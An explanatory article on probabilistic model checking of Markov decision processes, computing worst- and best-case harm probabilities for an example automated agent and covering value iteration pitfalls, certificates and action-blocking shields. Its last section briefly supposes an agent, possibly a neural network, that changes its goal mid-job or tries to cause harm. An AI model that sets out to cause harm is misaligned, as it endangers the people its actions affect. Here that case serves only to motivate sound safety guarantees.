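# Worst-case and average-case analysis of strategies in Markov decision processes

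## Markov decision processes and choices without probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly by choice. Chance events have known probabilities, but no probabilities are assigned to the choices. Engineers use MDPs to plan robots' routes, check communication protocols and manage power in electronic devices. MDPs are also used in economics, control theory and reinforcement learning (the training of software agents by reward). When safety is at stake, the question is usually how likely the system is ever to reach a state in which harm has happened.

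An MDP does not by itself determine the probability of harm, because that probability depends on how the choices are made. The analyst therefore has to assume something about them. Worst-case analysis assumes the way of choosing that makes harm most likely. Average-case analysis assumes one particular way of choosing, perhaps one observed in practice, or averages over several. The two can give very different probabilities for the same system, and which one to trust depends a good deal on what the choices represent.

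### States, actions and paths

Take an automated agent with a job to do. It starts in a state called *working*, and from there its options are as follows.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| *working* | *careful* | *done* 0.9, *fault* 0.1 |
| *working* | *fast* | *done* 0.6, *fault* 0.4 |
| *fault* | *repair* | *working* 0.9, *harm* 0.1 |
| *fault* | *continue* | *done* 0.5, *harm* 0.5 |

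The states *done* and *harm* are final: once the agent is in one of them, it stays there.

Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* formally defines an MDP as a finite set S of states, including an initial state, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function δ. It also attaches labels such as "hazard" to states so that requirements can refer to them. For a state s and an action a available in s, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states. For example, δ(*working*, *careful*) gives 0.9 to *done* and 0.1 to *fault*, while δ(*working*, *repair*) is undefined because there is nothing to repair yet. Every state needs at least one available action, or a run could get stuck, so each final state has a single action that leads back to the same state with probability 1.

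Each step therefore has two stages. First an action is chosen from those available, and then the next state is drawn at random according to δ. The model does not specify how the action is chosen, so this choice is called *non-deterministic*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. For example, a repair works with probability 0.9 whether it is the agent's first or tenth.

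A *path* records one run as an alternating sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. For example, one finite path starts in *working*, moves to *fault* under the action *careful*, returns to *working* under *repair*, and reaches *done* under *careful*. Paths can also be infinite, since the agent could in principle alternate between *working* and *fault* forever.

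If every state of an MDP has exactly one action, there are no choices to make, and the model is a purely probabilistic system called a *Markov chain*. The probability of a finite path in a Markov chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These products determine the probabilities of events over infinite runs, such as harm eventually occurring.

### Strategies and the chains they induce

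A *strategy*, also called a policy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that makes the choices in an MDP, turning it into a Markov chain. Formally, it is a function σ that maps a finite path (the history so far) to a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state.

Strategies differ in how much of the history they use. A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the current state. For example, it might always choose *careful* in *working* and *continue* in *fault*. A history-dependent strategy can choose different actions on different visits to the same state, such as *repair* after the first fault and *continue* after any later one. This example requires storing only whether a fault has already occurred, so it is called a finite-memory strategy, while other strategies require unbounded memory.

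Strategies also differ in whether they use randomness. A *deterministic* strategy picks one action after each history, while a *randomised* strategy may choose among the available actions at random, with any probabilities. The agent has exactly four strategies that are both memoryless and deterministic, since it has two actions in *working* and two in *fault*. If memory or randomness is allowed, it has infinitely many strategies.

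Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into its *induced Markov chain*. Suppose the history so far is ρ and ends in state s. The probability that the next action is a and the next state is t is then

σ(ρ)(a) × δ(s, a)(t),

the strategy's probability of the action times the model's probability of the outcome. Strictly speaking, the states of the induced chain are whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them, because a strategy may react to any difference in the past. Under a memoryless strategy, histories that end in the same state have the same future, and the chain folds back onto the original states.

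Take the memoryless strategy that picks *careful* in *working* and *continue* in *fault*. The induced chain goes from *working* to *done* with probability 0.9 and to *fault* with probability 0.1, and from *fault* to *done* or *harm* with probability 0.5 each. It has only three ways to end:

- *working*, *done*: 0.9
- *working*, *fault*, *done*: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- *working*, *fault*, *harm*: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

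The probability of harm under this strategy is 0.05, or one job in twenty.

The same rule applies to a strategy that uses both memory and randomness, but the calculation is longer. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, where a system has to execute a task. A safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. A risky procedure finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely, so that only a reset helps. On the first attempt, their strategy chooses the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6. From the second attempt on, it always chooses the safe one. The first attempt has four possible outcomes: a safe restart (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), a safe success (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), a risky success (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) and a risky failure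 (also 0.2).

The 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 in these products are facts about the system, or at least claims about it, while the 0.6 and 0.4 come from the strategy. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart by looking at the 0.42, so a probability of failure quoted for a system that involves choices may depend partly on an assumed strategy.

### Why there is no single probability of harm

The probability that the agent hits a fault on its first step is 0.1 under *careful* and 0.4 under *fast*. A strategy that randomises between the two can produce any value in between, and nothing in the MDP singles one out. The same is true of the probability of harm, which also depends on the choice in *fault*. Forejt and colleagues state that a probability space over the infinite paths exists only after all the non-determinism is resolved. Křetínský (2021), in *Quantitative Verification*, a set of lecture slides from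 the Technical University of Munich, says more bluntly that quantities in an MDP are "not defined per se".

Assigning equal probabilities to the open options means choosing a strategy, the uniform random strategy, which needs a justification like any other. Under this strategy, the chance of a fault on the first step is 0.25.

A non-deterministic choice is more general than a coin flip with an unknown bias. Such a coin would land on *fast* with the same probability at every visit to *working*, which makes it a memoryless randomised strategy. An MDP allows many other strategies, including one that chooses *careful* for the first nine visits and *fast* from then on. An observer who estimated the frequency of *fast* from those nine visits would be wrong about the tenth.

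Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, use the Monty Hall problem to show how much results can vary between strategies. In this game show puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may keep the first door or switch to the remaining one. As an MDP, the game starts with a chance step that leads to three states with probability 1/3 each. The contestant's door hides the car in one state and a goat in the other two. Each state has a non-deterministic choice between *keep* and *switch*. The strategy that always switches wins the car with probability 2/3, and the strategy that always keeps wins with probability 1/3.

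Another strategy keeps the chosen door in the state where it hides the car and switches in the two states where it hides a goat, so it wins with probability 1. Baier and colleagues call this strategy unrealistic because the contestant does not know which state the game is in. It still fits the definition of a strategy, which is a function of the full history, including facts hidden from the contestant.

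The largest and smallest probabilities of an event over all strategies, written Pmax and Pmin, are defined without choosing a particular strategy. In the Monty Hall MDP, Pmax for winning the car is 1, which no contestant could achieve without cheating. Whether such an extreme value is relevant depends on who or what makes the choices.

### Who makes the choice

Parker (2015), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Controller Synthesis*, lists four reasons for leaving a choice without a probability: the decisions of a controller, the behaviour of an adversarial environment, the order in which parallel components run, and deliberate abstraction or under-specification. The same mathematics applies to all four, although who or what makes the choice differs.

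When the choices belong to a controller, its designer can program the strategy. Knowing that some strategy keeps harm unlikely is therefore useful, because the designer can install it. Kwiatkowska and Parker give robotics and power management as typical uses. Baier and colleagues describe the task as finding a best case, but note that the usual methods assume the controller knows the complete history. They consider this unrealistic for an agent that is one of several and sees only part of what happens.

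The analyst does not control the choices an environment makes. A hostile environment contains an attacker who prefers harm, so the strategy that maximises harm is close to a prediction of what the attacker will do. Kwiatkowska and Parker cite work in which researchers analysed MDPs to find the attacker's best strategy for guessing PINs in attacks against hardware security modules, the devices that store cryptographic keys. An environment may also be merely unknown, as with the human user mentioned by Baier and colleagues, who may press the buttons in any order. The user has no wish to cause harm, but the analyst has no grounds for ruling out any sequence and so assumes the worst as a precaution, which gives little indication of what the user will probably do.

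Non-deterministic choice can also represent the order of parallel steps, which nobody chooses in the ordinary sense. When two processes are each ready to take a step, the one that goes first may depend on processor speeds, the operating system or network delays. If the steps are independent actions α and β, the run may contain αβ or βα, and a Markov chain cannot leave that order open. Baier and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that share a resource which only one may use at a time. When both are waiting, an arbiter tosses a fair coin, so each has probability 0.5 of entering. When at least one process is busy elsewhere, the choice of which process moves next is non-deterministic. A worst-case analysis of this model covers every order of steps without assumptions about the processors' relative speed, so its result also applies to machines that have not been built yet.

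Finally, a modeller may introduce choices through under-specification. For example, a program may branch on the value of some data. To keep the model small, the modeller can drop the data and replace the test with an open choice. In the real program, the test has a definite outcome each time, perhaps with a measurable frequency. The omitted detail determines that outcome, and adding it to the model would remove the choice. Without it, an analysis over all strategies covers every behaviour of the real program, but may also cover combinations of outcomes that the program never produces.

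The automated agent fits any of these descriptions with its numbers unchanged. Its owner may have programmed the choice between *careful* and *fast*, or a customer may in effect make it by setting the deadlines. In *fault*, a race between a maintenance process and the job may determine whether a repair happens before work continues, or the designers may not have written the fault handling yet.

A single model can also combine different descriptions of its choices. If the owner controls the choice in *working* and an attacker controls the choice in *fault*, a plain MDP analysis over all strategies assumes that one party controls both. The maximum is then computed as if the owner were helping the attacker, and the minimum as if the attacker were helping the owner. Modelling the owner and attacker separately requires a game with several players, an extension that Kwiatkowska and Parker also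 describe.

### From optimiser to opponent

The idea that the chooser in an MDP might be an opponent came late. Baier and colleagues trace the model to Bellman and Howard, who worked in the 1950s on optimisation in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run things. In that tradition the chooser is a decision-maker, and the purpose of the analysis is to find a good strategy for them to follow.

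Computer scientists arrived at the same mathematics while trying to verify programs. Randomised algorithms for distributed systems use coin tosses to break ties between processes, and a proof of correctness has to hold however the processes interleave. In *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, Hart, Sharir and Pnueli studied several processes that run asynchronously and may each use randomness. They gave conditions under which the processes reach a set of goal states with probability 1 under every fair schedule, which roughly means every schedule in which no process waits for ever for its turn. For finite state spaces, these conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985), which first appeared as an extended abstract in 1983, presented several methods for computing the worst-case probability that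 a program terminates.

Also in 1985, Moshe Vardi proposed a model that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis adopted and described in detail in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. It has two kinds of state. In a randomising state, the next transition is random, and in a non-deterministic state, a scheduler chooses it, possibly based on the history. This is an MDP in slightly different notation. To translate the automated agent, one would make *working* and *fault* non-deterministic states and add a randomising state for each of the four actions.

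A program in this model is correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. The automated agent fails this standard because every strategy has at least a 0.1 chance of leading to a fault, and every action in *fault* has at least a 0.1 chance of causing harm. The standard does not distinguish an agent that causes harm in one job in a hundred from one that causes harm in half its jobs.

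During the 1990s researchers extended the methods to numerical requirements by adding probability bounds to temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. An analyst could then require, for example, that an error have probability at most 0.1. Parker's slides give two readings of such a requirement. In verification, it must hold for all strategies, which suits situations where the analyst cannot control the choices. In strategy synthesis, only one strategy has to satisfy it, which suits a controller that will use that strategy. The second reading continues the older tradition of operations research. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that the same computation of optimal values serves both readings.

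## Finding the most and the least harmful strategy

For an event E and a strategy σ, let P^σ(E) be the probability of E in the Markov chain that σ induces. The two extremes are

Pmax(E) = sup P^σ(E) and Pmin(E) = inf P^σ(E),

where σ ranges over all strategies, including those that use memory and randomness. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no strategy exceeds, and the infimum (inf) is the largest number that no strategy falls below. A plain maximum might not exist, because the probabilities of infinitely many strategies could creep towards a limit without attaining it. This cannot happen when E is the event that a finite MDP ever reaches some set of target states, an event known as *reachability*. For reachability, some strategy attains each extreme.

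For the automated agent, Pmax of harm is 0.2, which the agent attains by always choosing *fast* and *continue*. Pmin is 1/91 (about 0.011), which it attains by always choosing *careful* and *repair*. The worst strategy is about eighteen times as likely to cause harm as the best one.

### Which extreme decides a requirement

Analysts often write requirements in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probability bounds. The formula P≤0.05[F *harm*] means that the probability of eventually reaching *harm* is at most 0.05, where F stands for "future". As Forejt and colleagues define it, a state satisfies such a formula only if the bound holds under every strategy. Their example requirements include a probability below 0.05 that two sensors fail simultaneously, and a probability of at least 0.8 that a sender has received n acknowledgements within k clock ticks.

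Infinitely many strategies cannot be checked one by one, but it is enough to compare the maximum probability of harm, Pmax(*harm*), with the safety threshold ν, the largest probability of harm that the requirement accepts. If Pmax(*harm*) ≤ ν, every strategy stays within the threshold; otherwise, at least one exceeds it. Similarly, every strategy meets a lower limit p on the probability of success exactly when the minimum probability of success, Pmin(*done*), is at least p.

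If the analyst only needs one good strategy to exist, as in strategy synthesis, the extremes swap places.

| Requirement | Holds for every strategy if | Holds for some strategy if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at most ν | Pmax(*harm*) ≤ ν (agent: 0.2) | Pmin(*harm*) ≤ ν (agent: 1/91) |
| Success at least p | Pmin(*done*) ≥ p (agent: 0.8) | Pmax(*done*) ≥ p (agent: 90/91) |

An agent can violate both a requirement and its opposite. With ν = 0.05, the agent violates "harm at most 0.05" because Pmax is 0.2, and it violates "harm above 0.05" because Pmin is about 0.011. Violating the first requirement only means that at least one strategy exceeds the 0.05 limit.

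In the table, the probabilities of success and harm add up to 1 because every run of the agent ends in *done* or *harm* with probability 1. If the agent also had an action *wait* that always led from *working* back to *working*, a limit on the probability of harm would no longer guarantee a minimum probability of success. Pmax(*harm*) would still be 0.2, but Pmin(*done*) would drop to 0 because an agent that waits forever never finishes.

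Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008) point out in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* that to see how an upper limit fails, it suffices to examine the Markov chain of the maximising strategy. The counterexample is a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. For the agent and ν = 0.05, the single path *working*, *fast*, *fault*, *continue*, *harm* is enough, since its probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

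Larger models may need a great many paths, and the most likely ones can be misleading. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, the most probable individual paths all go through the left branch of a chain, and the paths in that branch have a total probability of 0.4. The right branch has many more paths, each with a probability of at most 0.006, but their total probability is 0.6. An engineer who repaired only the left branch would leave a failure probability of at least 0.6. Andrés and colleagues therefore group similar paths and rank the groups.

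### When a strategy needs memory

For reachability, memoryless deterministic strategies can attain both Pmax and Pmin. Two histories that end in *fault* have the same available actions and the same transition probabilities from there on. If a strategy caused more harm after the first history than after the second, using the first behaviour in both cases would cause more harm overall, so remembering the history gives no advantage. Randomising gives none either, because the result of a random choice is a weighted average of the results of the individual actions, which never exceeds the largest of them.

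The search thus shrinks to a finite number of strategies, four in the agent's case:

| Choice in *working* | Choice in *fault* | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *fast* | *continue* | 0.2 |
| *fast* | *repair* | 0.0625 |
| *careful* | *continue* | 0.05 |
| *careful* | *repair* | 1/91 ≈ 0.011 |

Listing all memoryless deterministic strategies is infeasible for larger models. A model with 100 states and two actions in each state has 2^100 of them, more than 10^30.

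The argument fails if the past affects what still counts as success. Suppose the agent must finish within four steps. After a fault on the first step, the best action is *repair*, because the three remaining steps leave time to return to *working* and try again. After a second fault on the third step, the best action is *continue*, because a repair could no longer lead to *done* in the one remaining step. This strategy, with *careful* in *working*, succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.9855. The best memoryless strategy, *careful* and *repair*, reaches only 0.981. With a step limit, a strategy needs a finite amount of memory to track how many steps are left.

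Memory is also necessary for many events with a more complex structure in time. One example is the event that the agent causes harm after at least two faults. The agent makes this most likely by choosing *repair* after the first fault, so that a second can occur, and *continue* after the second. Verification tools handle such events by translating the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run and tracks the relevant facts, here the number of faults so far. They then combine the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the combined model includes the automaton's state, so a memoryless strategy is again enough in that model. As Andrés and colleagues describe for linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for events of this kind, the problem becomes one of reachability in the combined model.

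The translation can take a long time. According to Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, the extremes can be computed in polynomial time if the requirement is already a deterministic automaton, but the problem is complete for doubly exponential time if the requirement is an LTL formula. In practice the formula is the source of the difficulty, since *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives a running time that is doubly exponential in the formula but polynomial in the size of the MDP.

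### The optimality equations

To compute Pmax for reachability, give each state s an unknown x_s, the largest probability of reaching the target from s. These unknowns satisfy the *optimality equations*, also known as Bellman equations:

- x_s = 1 if s is a target state
- x_s = 0 if no strategy can reach the target from s
- x_s = max over actions a of Σ_t δ(s, a)(t) × x_t otherwise

The third line means that the value of a state is the highest value among its actions. An action's value is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For Pmin, the maximum becomes a minimum, and x_s = 0 wherever at least one strategy avoids the target with probability 1. Tools can find the states with value 0 from the graph of the MDP, because this step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

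For the agent, let w be the value of *working* and f the value of *fault*. The equations for Pmax of harm are

w = max(0.1f, 0.4f) and f = max(0.1 + 0.9w, 0.5).

The first equation gives w = 0.4f, so the second becomes f = max(0.1 + 0.36f, 0.5). The solution is f = 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.28 is less than 0.5, and so w = 0.2. Taking minima instead of maxima gives w = 0.1f and f = 0.1 + 0.09f, so f = 10/91 and w = 1/91.

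The equations for Pmax may have more than one solution. With the extra action *wait*, the first equation becomes w = max(0.1f, 0.4f, w), and any w from 0.2 to 1 satisfies the system. The true Pmax is always the least solution, which is 0.2 here. The extra solutions come from an *end component*, a part of the MDP in which a strategy can keep the system forever, such as *working* together with *wait*.

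End components also make it harder to derive a strategy from the solution. In the equations, *wait* and *fast* both have value 0.2, so they look equally harmful, yet an agent that always waits causes no harm. Forejt and colleagues avoid this mistake by replacing a state's action during the computation only when the new one is strictly better.

### Three ways to solve them

*Value iteration* starts with the value 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. Each round computes new values by inserting the current ones into the right-hand sides of the equations. For the agent, the values develop as follows.

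| Round | Pmax, *working* | Pmax, *fault* | Pmin, *working* | Pmin, *fault* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0109 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0109 | 0.10981 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.010981 | 0.10981 |

After n rounds, the values are the maximum and minimum probabilities of harm within n steps, so for a step limit of n, the tool runs exactly n rounds. Without a step limit, the values approach the true maximum and minimum from below. Pmax reaches its true value after two rounds because the most harmful strategy never returns to *working*. Pmin never reaches its true value of 1/91 because the least harmful strategy can repeat the loop of faults and repairs any number of times.

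*Linear programming* replaces each maximum with one inequality per action. For Pmax, the solver minimises w + f subject to w ≥ 0.1f, w ≥ 0.4f, f ≥ 0.1 + 0.9w and f ≥ 0.5. The smallest values that satisfy these inequalities are again w = 0.2 and f = 0.5. For Pmin, the inequalities are reversed and the solver maximises the sum. This method can give exact answers, but it scales badly. Forejt and colleagues left it out of their timing comparison because it could not handle the models. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) likewise describes the linear-programming algorithms with proven polynomial running times as impractical for most MDPs.

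*Strategy iteration*, usually called policy iteration, updates strategies instead of values. It starts from any memoryless deterministic strategy, computes the probability of harm from every state, and switches to a better action in each state that has one. Suppose the search for Pmax starts with *careful* and *repair*, whose values are w = 1/91 and f = 10/91. In *working*, *fast* would give 0.4 × 10/91 ≈ 0.044, up from 0.011. In *fault*, *continue* would give 0.5, up from 0.11. Both choices change, and the new values are w = 0.2 and f = 0.5. No further switch increases either value, so the search ends after one improvement. The search always ends because each new strategy is strictly better than the last and there are finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies.

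Verification tools usually use value iteration, which *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* attributes to its speed and scalability. Forejt and colleagues compared the methods in 2011 on models with between 166,016 and 1,870,338 states. A variant called Gauss-Seidel, which uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round, was always faster than ordinary value iteration. On the largest model, it took 14.4 seconds, compared with 16.6 for ordinary value iteration and 24.8 for strategy iteration. The number of states is a poor predictor of running time, since ordinary value iteration took more than ten minutes on one problem for the smallest model, where the values needed 90,861 rounds to settle.

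### How value iteration can understate harm

Value iteration usually stops once no value changes by more than some small ε in a round, often one millionth. This does not guarantee that the answer is accurate to within ε, because many small changes in later rounds could still add up to a large one.

Value iteration can stop far from the true maximum if *wait* is replaced with *idle*, a slightly imperfect version that leads back to *working* with probability 0.9999998, and to *done* and *harm* with probability 0.0000001 each. An agent that always idles will eventually end in *done* or *harm* with equal probability, so its chance of harm is 0.5, which is also Pmax. Value iteration reaches 0.2 in the second round, through *fast* and *continue*. In the third round *idle* becomes the better action, but it raises the value only to 0.20000006. This change is far below one millionth, so the computation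 stops, and the analyst gets a maximum of about 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the safety threshold were 0.3, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system meets it.

Less extreme cases appear in the literature. Forejt and colleagues warn that the stopping rule guarantees nothing, and in their worked example the computation stops 0.0015 below the true value with ε = 0.001. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give a five-state MDP where it stops at 0.42 with ε = 0.05, although the true maximum is 0.5. Choosing a smaller ε does not solve the problem in general. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note, crediting Haddad and Monmege, that for any ε there are inputs on which the result is arbitrarily wrong.

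Ordinary value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below, so its computed values are too low. This error is cautious when checking a lower limit on success, since the true Pmin(*done*) is at least as high as the computed one. It is dangerous when checking an upper limit on harm, because the true Pmax(*harm*) may lie above the threshold when the computed value lies below it. A computed value above the threshold is still conclusive, so ordinary value iteration can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

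It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that value iteration comes close enough on most case studies so far. However, the problem first appeared in specially constructed examples, and researchers have since found it in benchmarks and real case studies. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's experiments, ordinary value iteration gave wrong results on several benchmarks. Without an upper bound, the analyst cannot tell which results are wrong.

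### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's *interval iteration* adds the missing upper bound. It runs value iteration twice in parallel, once from 0 and once from 1, and stops when the two results are close enough. For Pmin of harm, the upper values for *working* are 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.019, 0.0145, 0.01171 and 0.011305 in rounds 0 to 6. With the lower value from the table above, this puts Pmin between 0.010981 and 0.011305 after six rounds.

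With *idle* available, the lower value for Pmax is still about 0.2 after three rounds, but the upper value is almost 1, so the analyst can see that the result is not yet usable. The method thus prevents a false answer here, but it reaches the correct one very slowly. Each round narrows the gap by only one part in five million, so the two values need roughly 65 million rounds to come within two millionths of each other.

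With *wait*, the gap would never close, because the upper value would stay at its starting value of 1, which also solves the equations. Before computing Pmax, interval iteration must therefore merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. Merging takes extra memory, which is often already scarce. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) presents another method that computes safe bounds. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, this method derives the upper bounds during the computation and makes larger improvements per round, but still requires merging end components.

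Hartmanns and Kaminski's *optimistic value iteration* takes advantage of the fact that the ordinary result is usually good. It has three steps:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until it stops.
2. Guess an upper bound by adding a small amount to every value.
3. Apply further rounds to the guess. If a round raises none of the values, the guess is a true upper bound. If the guess turns out to be wrong, return to step 1 with a smaller ε.

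The test in step 3 works because value iteration preserves order. If one list of values is at least as high as another in every state, it still is after both go through a round. The values that start from 0 begin below the guess. If a round does not raise the guess in any state, those values can never exceed it, and neither can their limit, which is the true extreme. With *idle*, a guess slightly above 0.2 fails the test because the next round raises the value of *working*.

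A correct guess can also fail the test. For the original agent, 0.2 for *working* and 0.6 for *fault* are valid upper bounds on Pmax, but a round raises the first to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the test does not confirm them. In principle, the method could keep making such guesses forever. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that it terminated on all 94 benchmark problems they tried, and that in most cases it took less than 50 per cent longer than ordinary value iteration.

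### Certificates that others can check

A program can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly. Kohlen and colleagues found that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains an omission, which affects only one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that in mcsta, an established tool, interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs because of how it is implemented. Rounding adds further errors, because computers store most fractions only approximately.

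One remedy is to prove the program itself correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Their proof covers the low-level code and its rounding, which always takes lower bounds down and upper bounds up. They built the verified code into mcsta and found its speed competitive with unverified tools.

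Another remedy leaves the program unverified but makes it produce a *certificate*, a short proof of its answer that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use the test from optimistic value iteration for this purpose. To certify that Pmax of harm is at most 0.2 for the agent, it is enough to supply the values 0.2 for *working* and 0.5 for *fault*. The reader can check them by hand:

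- *careful*: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, at most 0.2
- *fast*: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, at most 0.2
- *repair*: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, at most 0.5
- *continue*: 0.5, at most 0.5

No action raises a value, so no strategy can cause harm with a probability above 0.2. This bound holds regardless of how the numbers were found.

The reverse test, that each state has some action that does not lower its value, is too weak to prove lower bounds on Pmax. Assigning the value 1 to both *working* and *fault* would pass, because *wait* preserves that value, and this would falsely show that harm can be certain. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a number to each state that bounds its distance from the target along actions that do not lower the value. In *working*, the only such action is *wait*, which never gets closer to *harm*, so the false certificate fails.

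Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to the model checker Storm and proved a separate checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding, so they modified it to round in the safe direction and take smaller steps. Together, this version and an exact form of strategy iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. The certificates also helped them find bugs in their own implementation. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extended certificates to combinations of several requirements and to a class of temporal properties that includes LTL.

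### What the tools do and how far they scale

PRISM and Storm are two of the main tools for these computations. In 2019, Hartmanns and Kaminski wrote that PRISM reported the result of value iteration with the simple stopping rule as the definitive probability, and that several tools still used unsound value iteration by default. Storm could also compute with exact fractions on request, but the computation this required limited it to relatively small models. By 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote that most tools used variants of value iteration that return an interval around the true value, typically one millionth wide. An analyst who relies on a computed Pmax should therefore check which method and settings produced it.

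Certificates are practical for models of moderate size. In the experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million. Exact strategy iteration typically took up to twice as long with a certificate as without one, and interval iteration took 1.5 to 4 times as long. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states.

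For many models, memory runs out before time does. Hartmanns and Kaminski could not make several of their benchmarks large enough for value iteration to take even one second, because the list of states filled the memory first. Each added component tends to multiply the number of states, so ten components with ten states each can have up to 10^10 joint states.

The proofs of Chatterjee and colleagues also do not cover the step from the model's description to its list of states and transitions. No certificate can show that the probabilities in the description are right. If *fast* really led to a fault with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the agent's true Pmax would be 0.25, but the certificate for 0.2 would still pass every check. Interval MDPs allow for such errors by giving each probability a range instead of a single value.

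## Why the maximum bounds what a constrained system can do

The certificate for 0.2 depends only on the agent's actions and their probabilities, not on its goals, training or competence. The bound therefore holds even for an agent that is trying to cause harm, provided the model is right about what the agent can do.

### The bound and its proof

If a system behaves according to some strategy σ of the MDP, then

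P^σ(*harm*) ≤ Pmax(*harm*).

This follows directly from the definition, because Pmax is the supremum of a set that includes P^σ(*harm*). A step-by-step proof is longer, but it shows where the bound depends on the model.

Give each state s a value v(s): 0.2 for *working*, 0.5 for *fault*, 1 for *harm* and 0 for *done*. The certificate establishes that no action raises the expected value, so Σ_t δ(s, a)(t) × v(t) ≤ v(s) for every action a in every state s. For any strategy σ and any history ρ that ends in s, let h_n(ρ) be the probability that the agent is in *harm* after at most n further steps. We claim that h_n(ρ) ≤ v(s) for every n.

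For n = 0, h_0(ρ) is 1 if s is *harm* and 0 otherwise, so the claim holds. If it holds for n, then it also holds for n + 1:

h_{n+1}(ρ) = Σ_a σ(ρ)(a) × Σ_t δ(s, a)(t) × h_n(ρat)
≤ Σ_a σ(ρ)(a) × Σ_t δ(s, a)(t) × v(t)
≤ Σ_a σ(ρ)(a) × v(s) = v(s).

Here ρat is the history ρ extended by the action a and the state t. The second line uses the claim for n, and the third uses the check on each action. As n grows, h_n approaches the probability of ever reaching *harm*, so that probability is at most 0.2 from *working*. The strategy only sets the weights in an average of numbers that are each at most v(s), so the average is at most v(s) for every strategy.

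Many systems behave according to some strategy. A neural network whose memory nobody can inspect still chooses each action with some probability after each history, and these probabilities define a strategy. This holds even though the network may change its goal halfway through a job. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call protection by blocking actions "policy-agnostic" for this reason. They contrast it with methods that train a strategy together with a certificate, where the guarantee covers only the trained strategy.

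The bound is particularly useful while a system is still learning. In an example from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), a robot has to cross a grid while avoiding a janitor who moves around at random. Each move has a cost that depends on the surface, and the robot discovers the costs only by moving. Junges and colleagues first restrict the robot to a set of actions under which every strategy satisfies the safety limit, then use reinforcement learning to search for a low-cost route within that set. The bound therefore covers any bad choices the robot makes while it learns.

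### Removing actions

If an engineer blocks some actions but leaves at least one in every state, every strategy of the constrained MDP is also a strategy of the original MDP that never picks the blocked actions. The maximum over this smaller set of strategies cannot exceed the maximum over the larger set, so blocking actions cannot raise Pmax and, by the same reasoning, cannot lower Pmin.

| Blocked actions | Most harmful remaining strategy | Pmax(*harm*) | Pmin(*harm*) |
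|---|---|---|---|
| none | *fast*, *continue* | 0.2 | 1/91 |
| *continue* | *fast*, *repair* | 0.0625 | 1/91 |
| *fast* | *careful*, *continue* | 0.05 | 1/91 |
| *fast* and *continue* | *careful*, *repair* | 1/91 | 1/91 |
| *repair* | *fast*, *continue* | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| *careful* | *fast*, *continue* | 0.2 | 0.0625 |

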